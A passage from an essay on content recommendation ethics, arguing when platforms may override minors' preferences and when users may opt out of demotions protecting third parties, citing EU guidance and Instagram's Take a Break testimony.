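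The justification for overriding a child's behaviour is therefore different, and it doesn't depend on her survey answers. If a twelve-year-old says that extreme diet videos are worth her time, the platform should still keep them from her. In its non-binding 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the European Commission advises platforms to prioritise children's explicit feedback over what their behaviour suggests. That is sensible for choosing between harmless kinds of content, but neither a child's clicks nor her considered opinion should determine whether a platform shows her something dangerous.

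Age still matters within this group. A 17-year-old can usually explain why she wants a particular feed, and treating her like a nine-year-old would teach her little about managing it. A break reminder that is on by default, but that older teenagers can turn off, respects that difference. Parents also need accurate information to decide on a child's behalf. According to KERA News, Mosseri confirmed in court that parents could not have known at the time that only one or two in a hundred teenagers would use Take a Break. A parent who had read only that more than 90% of users kept it on might reasonably have thought the problem was under control.

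### Content that harms other people

A platform that demotes a post to protect someone other than the viewer is not being paternalistic, because it isn't acting for the viewer's good. Thoma's anti-paternalist ideal permits this because it allows others' interests to override a person's own view of what she wants. The platform needs evidence of harm to those other people, and users' considered wishes for their own feeds don't establish whether the demotion is justified.

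Whether users should be able to opt out of a demotion depends on the reason for it. If a platform demotes the video of the school fight because parents say it wastes their time, any parent who wants to see it should be able to get it back. If the platform demotes it to protect the teenagers being filmed, no viewer can waive that protection on their behalf. Similarly, the woman could switch off survey weighting to get her outrage clips back, but that would not restore a clip that gives out a stranger's home address. Platforms should say which reason they are acting on so that users can tell whether their own wishes should count.
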